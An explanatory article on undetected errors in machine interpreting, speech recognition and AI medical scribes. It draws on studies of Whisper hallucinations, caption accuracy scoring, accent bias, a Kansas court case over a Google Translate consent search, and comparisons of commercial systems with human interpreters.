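# Silent errors in AI interpreting, transcription and summaries

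## What is a silent error, and why can neither side see it?

A silent error is a mistake in an AI intermediary's output that nobody relying on the output notices when it matters. An AI intermediary translates, transcribes or summarizes what people say, and passes the result to another person or into a record. People then act on it, as when a patient takes the dose stated in a spoken translation, or a hospital doctor relies on a note from last month's appointment.

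There are three main kinds of AI intermediary. Machine interpreting is live automatic translation of speech, delivered as a voice or as captions. *Toward Machine Interpreting* (2025) explains that some scholars would reserve the name for future systems that can do everything a human interpreter does, but Lu and Fantinuoli (2025), in *Machine and Computer-assisted Interpreting*, apply it to any real-time translation of speech. Speech recognition converts speech into text, usually in the same language, and produces live television captions and meeting transcripts. Summarising systems write a shorter account of a conversation. The best-known example is the AI scribe, which listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note.

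### How the systems pass words along

Most commercial interpreting products have been cascades, or chains of separate systems. A speech recogniser turns the sound into text, a translation model translates it, and a synthetic voice reads out the result or the product shows it on a screen. Each stage typically works from the output of the stage before, so if the recogniser writes down the wrong word, the translation model translates the wrong word. Lu and Fantinuoli list this accumulation of errors among the known weaknesses of the design.

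End-to-end models, which are now reaching the market, recognise and translate speech in a single neural network. This removes the hand-over between the two steps, where errors can build up. It can also remove the written transcript, where someone might have spotted a wrong word, though some of these models still produce one.

An AI scribe is a chain too. *AI Scribes for Clinical Practice*, on the medical site LITFL, describes a speech recogniser that produces a transcript and a large language model that turns it into a structured note for the clinician to review. The language model is meant to rephrase the transcript and leave some things out, so a reader of the note cannot easily tell a sensible omission from a harmful one. Briva-Iglesias (2026), in *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, points out that a scribe in a multilingual clinic may be transcribing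 speech that another machine has already translated, in which case the note contains the errors of both systems.

### Who can see what

To catch an error, a person needs to have and understand both the source and the output. In a conversation through machine interpreting, neither person does. The speaker knows what she said but cannot judge the translation. The listener can tell whether the translation makes sense, but not whether it matches what she said. Together they have all the information needed to check it, but they can only share that information through the same system that may have made the mistake.

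A human interpreter is normally the only person in the room who understands both sides. Interpreters make mistakes too, but they can say when they did not catch something. Fantinuoli (2026), in *Bridging the Usability Gap*, argues that current systems have no equivalent. When the input is unclear, they typically produce the most probable output in fluent language, with no sign of doubt for the listener.

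Errors in same-language captions can go unnoticed for a similar reason. A deaf viewer reads the text but cannot hear the speech, and the presenter seldom watches the captions. Hearing viewers could compare the two, but they have little reason to.

Written records also have later readers, who may have neither the source nor the speaker. *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?*, in the Oman Observer, reports that scribe companies typically delete the audio and the transcript within weeks or months. UCLA Health keeps them for 14 days, and Microsoft stores them for up to 90 days for its Dragon Copilot scribe. After that, only the note remains, with whatever edits the doctor made. Patients can read the note but usually cannot access the recording or transcript, even before they are deleted. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three commercial scribes, observes that vendors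 usually offer the doctor's signature as reassurance. The doctor was there and is better placed than anyone else to check the note, but does so from memory.

### Errors that show and errors that do not

The mistakes themselves fall into four types:

- An omission is source content that is missing from the output.
- A distortion is source content that is present with its meaning changed.
- An addition is output that the source does not contain. Where nothing in the source supports it, the usual word is hallucination.
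- A misattribution puts words in the wrong person's mouth. Systems try to avoid this through diarization, which divides a recording by voice to establish who spoke when, and speaker attribution, which assigns the words to a named person or role.

Any of these errors can be serious or trivial. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) compared five commercial systems with 26 human interpreters working from English into Chinese. The study classed an error as major if it distorted, contradicted or left out the key message of a passage, and minor if it only made the interpretation somewhat less precise.

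A serious error is not necessarily easy to notice. Translation researchers distinguish fluency, which is how natural the output reads, from adequacy, which is how much of the source meaning it keeps. Someone who does not know the source language can judge fluency at a glance but usually cannot judge adequacy at all. In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) call translations that are fluent but inadequate "misleading". Such translations made up only 434 of the 43,911 segments they examined from a 2016 translation competition, or about 1%. In their pilot survey of 89 people, trust in the system dropped sharply after one clumsy translation but hardly changed after one misleading translation, even though participants then saw a correct human version. The survey used only one example of each type, so this result is only suggestive.

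Ding's material has examples of both obvious and silent errors. One speaker described a problem that "Google's Sycamore quantum computer" could solve in 200 seconds. One system's Chinese translation was an instruction to think about how Google became a towering tree, followed by a claim that the world had been spinning for 10,000 years. Listeners would know that the speaker didn't mean this, so they could ask about the missing content or look it up. Elsewhere, another system transcribed "raw computing power" as "real computing power" and carried the error into its translation. The Chinese sentence makes sense, so a listener has no reason to question it.

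Some errors fall in between, where an alert listener might question them. An interviewee mentioned "engineering leads" at his company, and the recogniser produced "leaks". The Chinese version then contained a statement that engineering information had leaked and a question about who was behind it. The next words, about no longer writing any code, fit badly with a security incident. A listener might notice the mismatch or might conclude that the company has a leak.

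Omissions are hard to notice for a different reason. The sentence still sounds smooth, so someone who hears two items of a list can't tell that there was a third. Ding argues that distortions are riskier, because they can leave the listener with wrong information and no sign that it is wrong, whereas an omitted detail leaves the listener with less information. Ding inferred this from the error counts and did not test any listeners.

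Whether readers notice an addition or misattribution depends heavily on what they already know. *One note in three* found that scribes had recorded patients' statements as physical examination findings in notes of telephone calls. Anyone who knows the consultation took place by phone can see that such an examination was impossible, but the same sentence would look routine in the note of an ordinary visit. In Ding's interview, one person said "thank you for having me" and the other replied "Not at all". A system merged the two turns into one Chinese sentence giving thanks for not having to attend in person. The two people in the studio would have known this was wrong, but a listener relying on the Chinese had only that sentence to go on.

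### What "live" takes away

Interpreters can't look up a word, reread a draft the next morning or hand it to a colleague before anyone uses it, as translators of documents can. Bakti (2025), in *The development of interpreting competence*, quotes Franz Pöchhacker's definition of interpreting as a "first and final rendition" of something the interpreter hears only once. Fantinuoli includes the same condition in the definition of machine interpreting, saying that people use the output immediately and nobody can edit it first.

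The pressure is greatest in simultaneous mode, where the system starts translating before the speaker has finished the sentence and has to choose a meaning without the rest of it. In consecutive mode, it waits for the end of a sentence or turn. Some products revise their on-screen captions as more speech comes in, but the same system makes the revisions, and the reader may already have moved on.

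AI scribes have more time, because the draft can wait for the doctor to check it. But by then the patient has usually gone home and cannot say that a detail is wrong.

### A traffic stop in Kansas

The American court case *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018) shows how these conditions combine. The facts come from the opinion of Carlos Murguia, the federal judge who decided it. At about 3 am on September 21, 2017, Kansas Highway Patrol trooper Ryan Wolting stopped a car with a suspended registration. The driver, Omar Cruz-Zamora, spoke very limited English, and Wolting spoke no Spanish. Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on his patrol car's laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish off the screen and answered in Spanish or simple English. They didn't use speech recognition, but the translation was live and nobody checked it.

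For a while this worked. Wolting learned that Cruz-Zamora came from El Paso, was going to see an uncle in Kansas City, and had borrowed his girlfriend's car. By his own account, Wolting then typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car", and pointed with two fingers to his eyes and then to the car. He testified that Cruz-Zamora answered "yeah, yeah go". Cruz-Zamora stood by the road without protest while Wolting searched the car and found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

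Wolting could not read the Spanish on the screen and relied on the fact that the answers seemed "appropriate", while Cruz-Zamora did not know what Wolting had typed. When somebody later put "Can I search the car" into Google Translate, it gave "¿Puedo buscar el auto?". Translating that back into English, a check called back-translation, gave "Can I find the car". *"Google Translate" and the Law of Consent Searches*, on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, explains that "search" can mean to look through something or to look for it, and "buscar" means to look for. "Yes" is a natural answer to either question, so it did not show which one Cruz-Zamora had understood.

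The mistake came to light only because there was a prosecution and a recording. Cruz-Zamora asked the court to exclude the drugs from evidence, saying he had not understood that Wolting was asking for permission. A professional interpreter transcribed and translated the audio from the patrol car's camera. Another reviewed the recording and counted nine times that Cruz-Zamora said he did not understand. Just before the supposed consent he said "No, how?", and after Wolting typed some more he said "Ah, okay. Yeah...yeah. Go. Yes." Nobody kept a record of what Wolting typed or what appeared on the screen, so the Spanish sentence is a reconstruction.

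Murguia ruled on June 4, 2018 that the government had not proved consent. He wrote that it was impossible to know how the driver, Cruz-Zamora, had read the question. The government argued that even if consent was not proved, Wolting had relied on the translation in good faith, and that someone who speaks no Spanish could never tell whether a translation from Google or a live interpreter was accurate. Murguia accepted that an officer might reasonably use the tool to ask for a name or a destination, but not to obtain consent to a warrantless search, and he excluded the drugs.

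The government had cited a 2017 Texas case in which a court upheld a search after an officer used "¿Puedo buscar?". But in that case the officer had first asked in English, and the driver had responded by opening the trunk, which was evidence of understanding that did not depend on the translation. Murguia found nothing as clear in the Kansas recording.

### Error rate and silent-error rate

Cruz-Zamora said nine times that he did not understand, so those failures of communication were noticed, and Wolting rephrased some of his questions. The failure that led to the court case looked like a success. A silent-error rate counts only the mistakes that nobody relying on the output notices in time, so it equals the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that go unnoticed. Suppose one captioning system makes 20 errors an hour and viewers spot 95% of them, while another makes 5 and viewers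 spot 40%. The first system leaves one silent error an hour, and the second leaves three.

Television captioning comes closest to measuring silent errors, through the NER scoring model. Assessors compare the captions with the audio and deduct points for each error. GALMA, a media accessibility group at the University of Vigo, explains in *Respeaking* that assessors deduct 0.25 points for a minor error, which viewers can recognise, and 1 point for a serious error, which viewers don't recognise because the false text looks correct. The accuracy score is the number of words minus the points deducted, as a percentage of the number of words, and captions need 98% to be fit for broadcast. A thousand words of captions can therefore pass with 80 minor errors or 20 serious ones.

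Romero-Fresco and Fresno (2023), in *The accuracy of automatic and human live captions in English*, used the method to compare software with people. In a 2020 test on three short clips, automatic captions contained 1,295 errors and stenographers' captions contained 307. But only 1% of the automatic errors were serious, compared with 4% of the stenographers', so the software made about 13 misleading errors and the stenographers about 12.

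The tie may not be exact, because the percentages are rounded and assessors, not viewers, decided which errors a viewer would miss. The model also has a middle category, "standard" errors, which includes lost ideas that a viewer may not know are missing. The software made roughly 310 of these, against 55 for the human captioners. A 2021 test on different programmes did not find a tie. Automatic captions had 606 errors to the human captioners' 89, and about 18 serious ones to 2, so the gap in misleading captions was proportionally at least as wide as the gap in errors overall. Speech recognition has changed a good deal since both tests, but in both, the total number of errors was not enough to work out how many were serious.

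## How does a misheard sound become a fluent, wrong sentence?

The same stretch of sound usually fits several different words. People swallow syllables, rooms are noisy, and many words sound alike to begin with. A speech recogniser therefore combines two kinds of evidence: how well each candidate fits the sound, and how likely it is as a piece of text, given what usually follows the words before it. Stanford's *Speech Recognition Introduction*, a set of lecture slides, gives the classic version of the rule, which is to choose the words that maximise

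P(sound | words) × P(words)

The first factor is the probability of that sound if someone says those words. The second is the probability that someone says those words, before considering the sound.

### Fifteen or fifty

Suppose a nurse tells a patient to take fifteen milligrams of a medicine. In the recogniser's training text, "fifty" follows words like these nine times as often as "fifteen", so the context favours "fifty" by 9 to 1. The room is noisy, and the sound favours "fifteen" by only 3 to 1. Multiplying the sound and context weights gives "fifteen" a score of 3 × 1 and "fifty" a score of 1 × 9. The probability of "fifteen" is 3 / (3 + 9), or 0.25, so the system writes "fifty". In a quiet room, the sound might favour "fifteen" by 50 to 1. Its probability would then be 50 / (50 + 9), or about 0.85, and the system would write the right dose.

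"Take fifty milligrams" reads as well as "take fifteen milligrams". Users don't see the 0.25 probability unless the product shows it as a confidence score.

Choosing the more likely word keeps the total number of errors down. When the sound and context are like those in the noisy room, the speaker has said "fifty" three times out of four, so a system that wrote "fifteen" would be wrong more often. But the remaining errors all affect people who said the less expected word, such as a nurse prescribing an unusually low dose.

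Engineers can adjust the balance between sound and text in some systems. *Towards explainable reference-free speech intelligibility evaluation of people with pathological speech* (2026) uses a common formula that multiplies the logarithm of the text score by a chosen weight, then adds the logarithm of the sound score. At a weight of one half, the context's 9 to 1 odds would count as 3 to 1, and "fifteen" and "fifty" would tie.

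Most recent recognisers have no such dial, because a neural network learns the balance from examples. In Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, an encoder turns the audio into numbers and a decoder writes the text a piece at a time, using both the audio and the text it has already written. A wrong word therefore becomes part of the context for the next one. Some newer recognisers feed the audio into a large language model already trained on a great deal of written text.

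This knowledge of language is very useful. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) compared nine recognisers on recordings of Americans reading set sentences. The word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken) was 32% for a system with no language model and 4.7% for the best system built on a large language model, although the two were also trained on different recordings. But when the sound is weak or ambiguous, the same systems can produce plausible, incorrect text (*NLE*, 2026).

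In one of Ginjala and colleagues' examples, a speaker with an Indian accent read out "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys". Whisper large-v3 transcribed this as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens", which reads naturally and is a far more common thing to say.

Numbers are especially risky because many different numbers can make sense in the same sentence. *MultiMed* (2024), which tested medical speech recognition, found "lung cancer" transcribed as "long cancer" and "4 to 5" transcribed as "45". Most readers would easily correct "long cancer", but "45" doesn't look like an error. *SpeakPay* (2026) adapted Whisper to spoken payments in Nepali, and the adapted system still got exactly one number wrong in 25 of 60 test recordings. Some amounts gained or lost a zero, and 800 became 5800. The extra 5 probably appeared because the Nepali words for "rupees" and "five" sound similar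 and often occur together in the training data.

### When the language model takes over

*Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (Kuang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes more drastic failures in recognisers built on language models. A speaker who mixed Chinese and English might get a transcript entirely in one language. If a speaker said "please translate", the model might follow the words as an instruction and produce a translation instead of transcribing them.

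At each step, their remedy keeps only the candidates with at least 55% of the leading candidate's probability, then checks these against the sound again and picks the best fit. On test sets made up of such failures, it removed between 39% and 57% of them, depending on the recogniser. However, only 29% of the transcripts that no longer showed the failure were faithful, and 52% had ordinary recognition errors instead. The method would not help the patient in the noisy room either, because "fifteen" has only a third of the probability of "fifty" and would be dropped before the check against the sound.

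### When nobody is speaking

If noise completely drowned out the nurse's number, the sound would favour neither word, and the system would choose "fifty" from context alone, which gives it a probability of 0.9. The same can happen with whole sentences during silence or background noise, when the system produces text that was common in its training data. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, explains that Whisper's decoder learned to write fluent text and is poor at stopping. When the audio contains no speech, it falls back on stock phrases such as "thank you for watching" and the Russian for "to be continued".

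As a safeguard, Whisper estimates the probability that a recording contains no speech. But *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) points out that the decoder that writes the text also produces this estimate, so it isn't an independent check.

In the best-known study of these inventions, *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) used interviews from AphasiaBank, a research archive of people with and without aphasia (a language disorder that often follows a stroke). They cut the speech of 437 people into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and ran them through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. Invented text tended to change from one run to the next, so they looked for segments where the two transcripts differed and were longer than what the person had said, then checked these by hand.

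They found 187 segments (1.4%) with invented text in at least one run, and about 1% of all transcriptions contained whole invented phrases or sentences. The true figure is probably higher, because the method missed any invention that was identical in both runs. They classed 38% of the affected transcriptions as harmful, because the invented text described violence, made up names, relationships or illnesses, or imitated an authority such as a broadcaster. Some additions were clearly out of place, such as a web address at the end of a fairy tale, but others fit the context. When one speaker described a girl calling her father to rescue a cat from a tree, Whisper added "That's my daughter."

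Invented text appeared in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from people without it. Koenecke and colleagues suspected that pauses contributed to the difference. On average, 41% of each recording from a person with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% in the other group, and recordings with a larger share of silence were more likely to produce invented text. But the difference in silence within each group was small (among people with aphasia, 42.4% for recordings that produced invented text and 40.6% for the rest), so pauses are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

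By December 2023 OpenAI had updated Whisper, and only 12 of the 187 segments still resulted in invented text. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies produced no invented text on the same segments, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had picked those segments because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison could not reveal segments where only another company's system failed.

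### Do newer recognisers still invent text?

Speech recognisers from companies other than OpenAI also invent text. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading recognisers, four versions of OpenAI's Whisper and three NVIDIA systems, on 57,390 segments of company earnings calls. Annotators then listened to 3,611 segments, chosen mainly because the recognisers disagreed about them, and marked any text that matched nothing in the audio. The share of these segments with invented text ranged from 21% to 44% depending on the recogniser, and the NVIDIA systems were in the middle of that range.

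These clips were deliberately hard, so the percentages do not describe everyday use. But even if the recognisers had transcribed everything else correctly, segments with invented or endlessly repeated text would still make up between 1.3% and 2.6% of the whole collection.

Most of the inventions were short and ordinary, such as "you", "okay" and "thank you", but a language model rated more than 38% of the inventions from three of the recognisers as severe. Inventions also appeared in transcripts that were otherwise nearly perfect, and a standard measure of how unnatural a text looks was little help in finding them.

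Recordings with no speech give a clearer test, because any text is wrong. Zolkepli found that Whisper large-v3 wrote words on 62% of clips of quiet room noise, 97% of music clips and 90% of clips of other sounds. With Whisper's built-in filter switched on, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found that the same model produced text on between 21% and 76% of clips across three collections of everyday noises. The filter, the choice of sounds and whether a stray full stop counts as text all contribute to the difference. Whisper is no longer the most accurate recogniser, but large-v3 is still downloaded about 4.6 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, by Zolkepli's count.

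Newer models vary in how often they produce text when there is no speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that four recent speech recognisers, including Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, wrote text for 25% to 36% of noise-only files, while a model trained to register uncertainty in the sound did so for 4.5%. On a silent clip in *MECAT* (2025), the small model Qwen2.5-Omni 3B reported someone saying "I'm gonna be a daddy", while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly reported no speech.

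Live services show the clearest sign of progress. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, who work at a company that makes dictation software, tested eleven current systems in October and November 2026 for *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026). On ten clips of silence or background noise, OpenAI's older Whisper-1 service wrote text every time, often "Thank you for watching." Two newer OpenAI services, GPT-Realtime-Whisper and GPT-Live-Transcribe, wrote none. Ten clips are too few to show that the problem is gone, but the results suggest that developers can now avoid much of it by choosing a different service.

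### What the remedies cost

The most common remedy is to remove silence before the audio reaches the recogniser. A small program called a voice activity detector decides which stretches contain speech, and the product discards the rest. In Mansoor and colleagues' tests, their own installation of Whisper produced text for six of the ten clips without speech. When they first removed the silence with Silero, a widely used detector, Whisper produced text for none of them.

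But Silero also discarded whispers, which raised the word error rate on whispered English from 10% to 51%, mostly through missing words. On recordings of 107 other people, the rate rose from 11.5% to 38%. Another detector, TEN, kept most of the whispering but let through text on two of the ten clips. Discarding silence can therefore replace invented text that a reader might question, such as a patient thanking the doctor for watching, with an omission that isn't visible in the transcript.

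Other developers retrain the model on noise paired with an empty transcript. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper trained partly on such material, and it wrote words for only 17% of the room-noise clips. But it also recovered only 41% of short spoken phrases, compared with 70% for Whisper large-v3. Zolkepli thinks the model had learned to write less in general, and could not distinguish silence from speech much better than before.

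Zolkepli added recordings of a synthetic voice saying "thank you for watching" and thousands of similar phrases, to teach the model both when to write each phrase and when to leave it out. The best version wrote words for 2.4% of room-noise clips and transcribed 83% of the spoken phrases. It still wrote words for 48% of real recordings without speech, down from almost 100%, and its average accuracy across 58 languages fell.

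Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala changed Whisper without retraining it. They compared the decoder's internal activity on noises that had produced text with its activity on noises that had not, then subtracted the difference while the model was running. Averaged over three sizes of Whisper and three sound collections, the rate at which non-speech audio produced text fell from 31% to 3.7%. Depending on the model and the recordings, the system also discarded between 0.4% and 10% of speech clips. They suggest that a product could keep uncertain clips and mark them for review, which would make otherwise silent omissions visible.

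### Whose words go wrong most often?

Error rates differ between groups of speakers. In Ginjala and colleagues' recordings of Americans, everyone read from the same set of sentences, so differences in vocabulary cannot explain the gaps. Black speakers had the highest error rate with all nine recognisers. The most accurate one, Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, got 8.5% of their words wrong, compared with 2.8% for White speakers. Whisper large-v3 had a much smaller gap (10.2% for Black speakers and 9.4% for White speakers), but only because it did worse for White speakers. The newer Qwen3-ASR makes fewer errors for Black speakers than Whisper does, but still three times as many as it makes for White speakers.

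Accent made a large difference in a second set of recordings, in which volunteers read sentences aloud. Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 3.6% for Canadian accents and 19% for Indian ones, and a much smaller version of Whisper did better on the Indian accents. Added words made up half of large-v3's errors on Indian-accented speech. Most of the added words were repeated phrases or small grammatical words, but about 9% were new content that changed the meaning. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B ranged from 4.4% to 8.0% across six accents, so a gap as wide as Whisper's is avoidable. Moderate background noise, however, raised Qwen's error rate for Indian accents from 7.8% to 11.3%, while its rate for Canadian accents hardly changed.

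Dialects can be harder still. In Mansoor and colleagues' tests, error rates ranged from about 3% to 14% on Egyptian speakers' standard Arabic, but were roughly 50% or higher for every system on Emirati Arabic. Each set had only 20 clips, and some of the "errors" may be correct words spelled differently, because Arabic dialects have no standard spelling. Even so, 14 of the 20 Emirati clips were difficult for all eleven systems, so changing supplier would not have helped those speakers.

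How someone speaks on a given day also matters. Four of the eleven systems left out more than a quarter of the words in whispered messages, while the others left out at most 3%. Zoom's service and GPT-Live-Transcribe had error rates of 7.4% and 7.3% on normal speech in a quiet room, but 35% and 9% when the speaker whispered. AssemblyAI's services dropped the last few words of some messages, so the sentence ended early. When several people were talking in the background and the microphone was across the room, every system had an error rate of at least 39%, again mostly because of missing words.

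Transcription systems can also lose speech when people switch languages. Mansoor and colleagues joined clips in English and another language, then set each system to expect only English. Gemini, Deepgram and one version of Whisper lost the other language in 86% to 99% of recordings. Sometimes they omitted it entirely, and Whisper sometimes translated it into English. If a family member adds a sentence in the patient's language, it could therefore be missing from the record or appear to have been spoken in English.

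The main evidence on speech impairments is still Koenecke and colleagues' figures from 2023, and newer recognisers may behave differently. Ginjala and colleagues tested the effect of pauses by inserting silence into ordinary recordings. Whisper's error rate rose steadily with longer silences, while Qwen3-ASR's barely changed. That is encouraging for people who pause a lot, although aphasia affects much more than pauses.

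### How a translation can hide the mistake

In a cascade, a plausible error such as "fifty" passes straight into the translation. Odd-looking errors can become harder to notice once translated, because the translation model is also trained to produce natural sentences.

*An experiment in error analysis of real-time speech machine translation* (Di Nuovo, 2023) gives an example from a live captioning tool that the European Parliament was testing in 2022. A French-speaking member said that protecting citizens from online hate was a good use of the most advanced technologies. The recogniser put a full stop in the middle, giving "Here is a good use. The most advanced technologies." The Italian translation kept the break, so an Italian reader could see that something was off. The recogniser also turned "Et voici aussi" ("and here too is") into the awkward "En voici aussi", but the Italian translation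 was a normal "this is also", so the reader had no sign of the error.

The error did no harm because the Italian was close to what the speaker meant. Di Nuovo's annotators gave the translations fewer penalty points than the transcripts, which may mean that translation repairs some recognition errors. *Integrating automatic speech recognition into remote healthcare interpreting* (2025), a pilot study with human interpreters, reports a more important repair. The recogniser transcribed a daily steroid dose of 60 mg as "60 minutes", and ChatGPT corrected it to "60 mg" when summarising the transcript for the interpreter.

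Repairs like this replace an unlikely phrase with a likely one, which works here because "60 minutes" can't be a dose. The same process can go wrong when several phrases are likely. If the recogniser had written a garbled "fif milligrams", a later model might well complete it as "fifty", and the listener would lose the only clue that the number was uncertain.

### Waiting or rewriting

Later words often clarify what an earlier one was. Suppose the nurse goes on, "Take fifteen milligrams, half of your usual thirty." If the second part favours "fifteen" by 20 to 1, the odds become 3 × 20 for "fifteen" to 9 for "fifty". The probability of "fifteen" rises from 0.25 to about 0.87, so the system now identifies the right word, but a second or two after it needed to display a word.

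When a captioning system needs more context to identify a word, it can hold the text back, but then the captions trail behind the speaker and a deaf viewer may miss the chance to reply. Or it can show "fifty" at once and change it to "fifteen" when more context arrives, which gives the reader text quickly but requires them to notice the change. Many systems combine the two, showing provisional text and fixing it after a pause. A synthetic voice has less room to revise, because it would have to correct itself aloud.

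Mansoor and colleagues' results give an idea of how much waiting longer improves a transcript's accuracy. OpenAI's Whisper-1, which transcribes the whole recording after the speaker stops, had an error rate of 5.5% on normal English speech and typically took 1.85 seconds to deliver the text. OpenAI's live version of Whisper took 0.74 seconds and had an error rate of 8.2%, though the two may also use different versions of the model. Shortening GPT-Live-Transcribe's adjustable delay from "low" to "minimal" raised the error rate from 7.4% to 9.3% on normal speech and from 8.8% to 13.6% on whispers.

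These figures cover only the final text. If a caption showed "fifty" for two seconds and then changed to "fifteen", it counts as correct, even if the patient had already read it and looked away.

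## How often does machine interpreting go wrong, and how does it compare with people?

The same machine interpreting system can beat most human interpreters on one recording and lose to nearly all of them on another. Ding's comparison, posted in November 2026, shows this by testing five commercial systems and 26 interpreters on the same material. The systems were Tencent Meeting, Microsoft Teams, Youdao, iFlyrec and Doubao, in the versions available in late February 2026. Fourteen of the interpreters were professionals with about ten years' experience on average, and twelve were advanced students.

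The interpreters translated two English recordings into Chinese while the speaker was talking. One was a prepared speech on AI that Rishi Sunak gave as British prime minister in 2023, and the other was an interview with Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Ding slowed both down by 10% and took two parts of about seven minutes from each. The interpreters learned the topic only on arrival, but each could see an automatic English transcript for two of the four parts.

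Two expert raters, one of them Ding, divided each part into about 25 key messages and counted the errors. The score is

major errors + (minor errors ÷ 5)

so a lower score is better. On the second part of the speech, the product that Ding calls System B made 5 major errors (4 distortions and 1 omission) and 10 minor ones. Its score was therefore 5 + 10/5, or 7.0. The weighting comes from an informal poll in which ten interpreters estimated how many minor errors do as much damage as one major error.

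| | Speech, part 1 | Speech, part 2 | Interview, part 1 | Interview, part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System B | 7.0 | 7.0 | 14.4 | 17.4 |
| System E | 8.8 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 14.4 |
| System C | 10.4 | 15.8 | 15.0 | 18.2 |
| System D | 26.2 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 23.4 |
| System A | 29.8 | 34.8 | 20.8 | 22.4 |
| Professionals (average) | 11.1 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 9.1 |
| Students (average) | 19.3 | 16.6 | 11.8 | 15.7 |

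System B beat 22 of the 26 interpreters on the first part of the speech and 21 on the second. On the interview, it beat 3 on the first part and 6 on the second. Among the 14 professionals, it beat 10 on the first part of the speech and 9 on the second, but only one on each part of the interview. Counting a major error as three or ten minor ones, or ignoring minor errors, moved System B up or down a few places, but it still ranked much higher on the speech than on the interview.

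Systems A and D did worse than every interpreter, including the students, on all four parts. Ding assigned the letters at random and doesn't say which product is which, so a buyer can't use the results to choose between the products.

The professionals did better on the interview than on the speech, while System B's score at least doubled. Prepared speeches usually pack in more information, which strains an interpreter's memory. Interviews are looser, but the speakers hesitate, correct themselves and rely on what they said earlier. These differences may explain the pattern, but Ding used only one recording of each kind. The interview was also faster and had two people talking, so Ding can't separate these effects. Both recordings had native speakers with standard accents, so the systems would probably do worse in many real meetings.

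System B was unreliable even though it beat most interpreters. It made five major errors among about 25 key messages, so roughly one message in five came across wrongly or not at all. On the first part of the interview, it made 11 major errors, enough to affect more than two messages in five. The five systems averaged about 14 major errors on that part, and the 26 interpreters averaged about 7.

### Distortions and omissions

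System B and the best interpreters had similar scores on the speech but made different mistakes. On the second part, the eight best interpreters averaged 6.0, close to System B's 7.0. These interpreters averaged about one major distortion, compared with System B's four, and between two and three small shifts of meaning, compared with its nine. But they also averaged about ten minor omissions, many of them items from lists, while System B made none. When Sunak listed the growth, jobs and change that AI would bring, interpreters often dropped one or more of the three, while the strongest systems generally kept them all.

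The pattern was stronger in the interview. In its first part, the five systems averaged 12.8 major distortions and 0.8 major omissions, while the interpreters averaged 4.0 and 3.1.

Some of the distortions are easy to miss. Describing paperwork for benefits tribunals, Sunak said "Before, a week's work could produce around 11", and added that the same job now takes less than an hour. System B mistranslated the first part into Chinese as saying that only about 11 could be finished before a week's work was complete. A listener would still gather that the work had become faster, but would have no reason to suspect the error.

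Some of the interpreters' omissions were serious too. The best eight mostly dropped details and averaged 1.5 major omissions on the second part of the speech, while the weakest eight averaged nine. Listeners relying on the weakest eight would have missed about a third of the key messages, perhaps without knowing it. The study had no real listeners, so it can't show which kind of error did more harm.

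The raters also traced the source of each major error by comparing it with the English transcript on the screen. In the second part of the speech, they attributed between 62.5% and 87.9% of major errors to speech recognition, depending on the system. For System B it was four out of five. Sometimes the words were right but the punctuation was wrong. Sunak said the UK was well placed to create the world's first safety institute, but System E's transcript had a full stop after "create". The Chinese translation became praise for the UK's advantages in innovation, followed by the name of the institute as a stray fragment.

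In the interview, speech recognition still accounted for 94% of System D's major errors and 83% of System A's, but only 2 of System B's 11 and 3 of System C's 11. Those two systems often had the right English words but chose the wrong meaning. When Amodei said of AI's progress that "that march has just been constant", four of the five systems, but none of the interpreters, translated "march" as the month. Better speech recognition would therefore have prevented most of System B's major errors in the speech, but few of those in the interview. The attribution is not certain, because a product may not translate from the transcript it displays.

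The raters scored the quality of the Chinese separately, and on this the best system, System E, beat 11 of the 26 interpreters on each part of the speech and none on the interview. On average, the three strongest systems (B, C and E) were more accurate and produced more natural Chinese on the speech than on the interview. Listeners to the speech would have heard fewer errors, but they would also have had fewer clumsy phrases to alert them to the errors that remained.

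### The World Health Organization's test

Machine interpreting can fail even on formal speeches, as the World Health Organization (WHO) found when it tested Wordly, a commercial service. WHO's 2025 *Report on WORDLY AI Interpretation* explains that departments had asked whether AI could keep their meetings multilingual when money was short. WHO's interpreting team chose 18 speeches from the 2024 World Health Assembly, three in each of the organization's six official languages. The speeches averaged a little under three minutes. Wordly interpreted each one into the other five languages, producing 90 interpretations.

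Graders gave each segment of one or two sentences 1 point if it was good, half a point if it was poor and nothing if it was unacceptable. The pass mark was 75%. Only one interpretation passed, from English into French, with 83%. The average score was 46%, and the lowest was 5%. Interpretations of English speeches had the highest average, 54%, and those of French speeches had the lowest, 36%. Among target languages, Chinese had the lowest average, 40%.

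Many of the errors would have been obvious. Greece became "Chris" and Haiti became "Heidy". A Bangladeshi speaker ended with the national slogan "Joy Bangla", and Wordly treated it as the name of the person chairing the meeting.

Other errors would have passed for ordinary content at a health meeting. A French speaker mentioned hepatitis, which became Ebola in the Arabic output. An Arabic speaker said that maternal mortality had fallen "by about 70%", which was rendered in French and Russian as "to about 70%", a fall of only about 30%. Either improvement would have been plausible.

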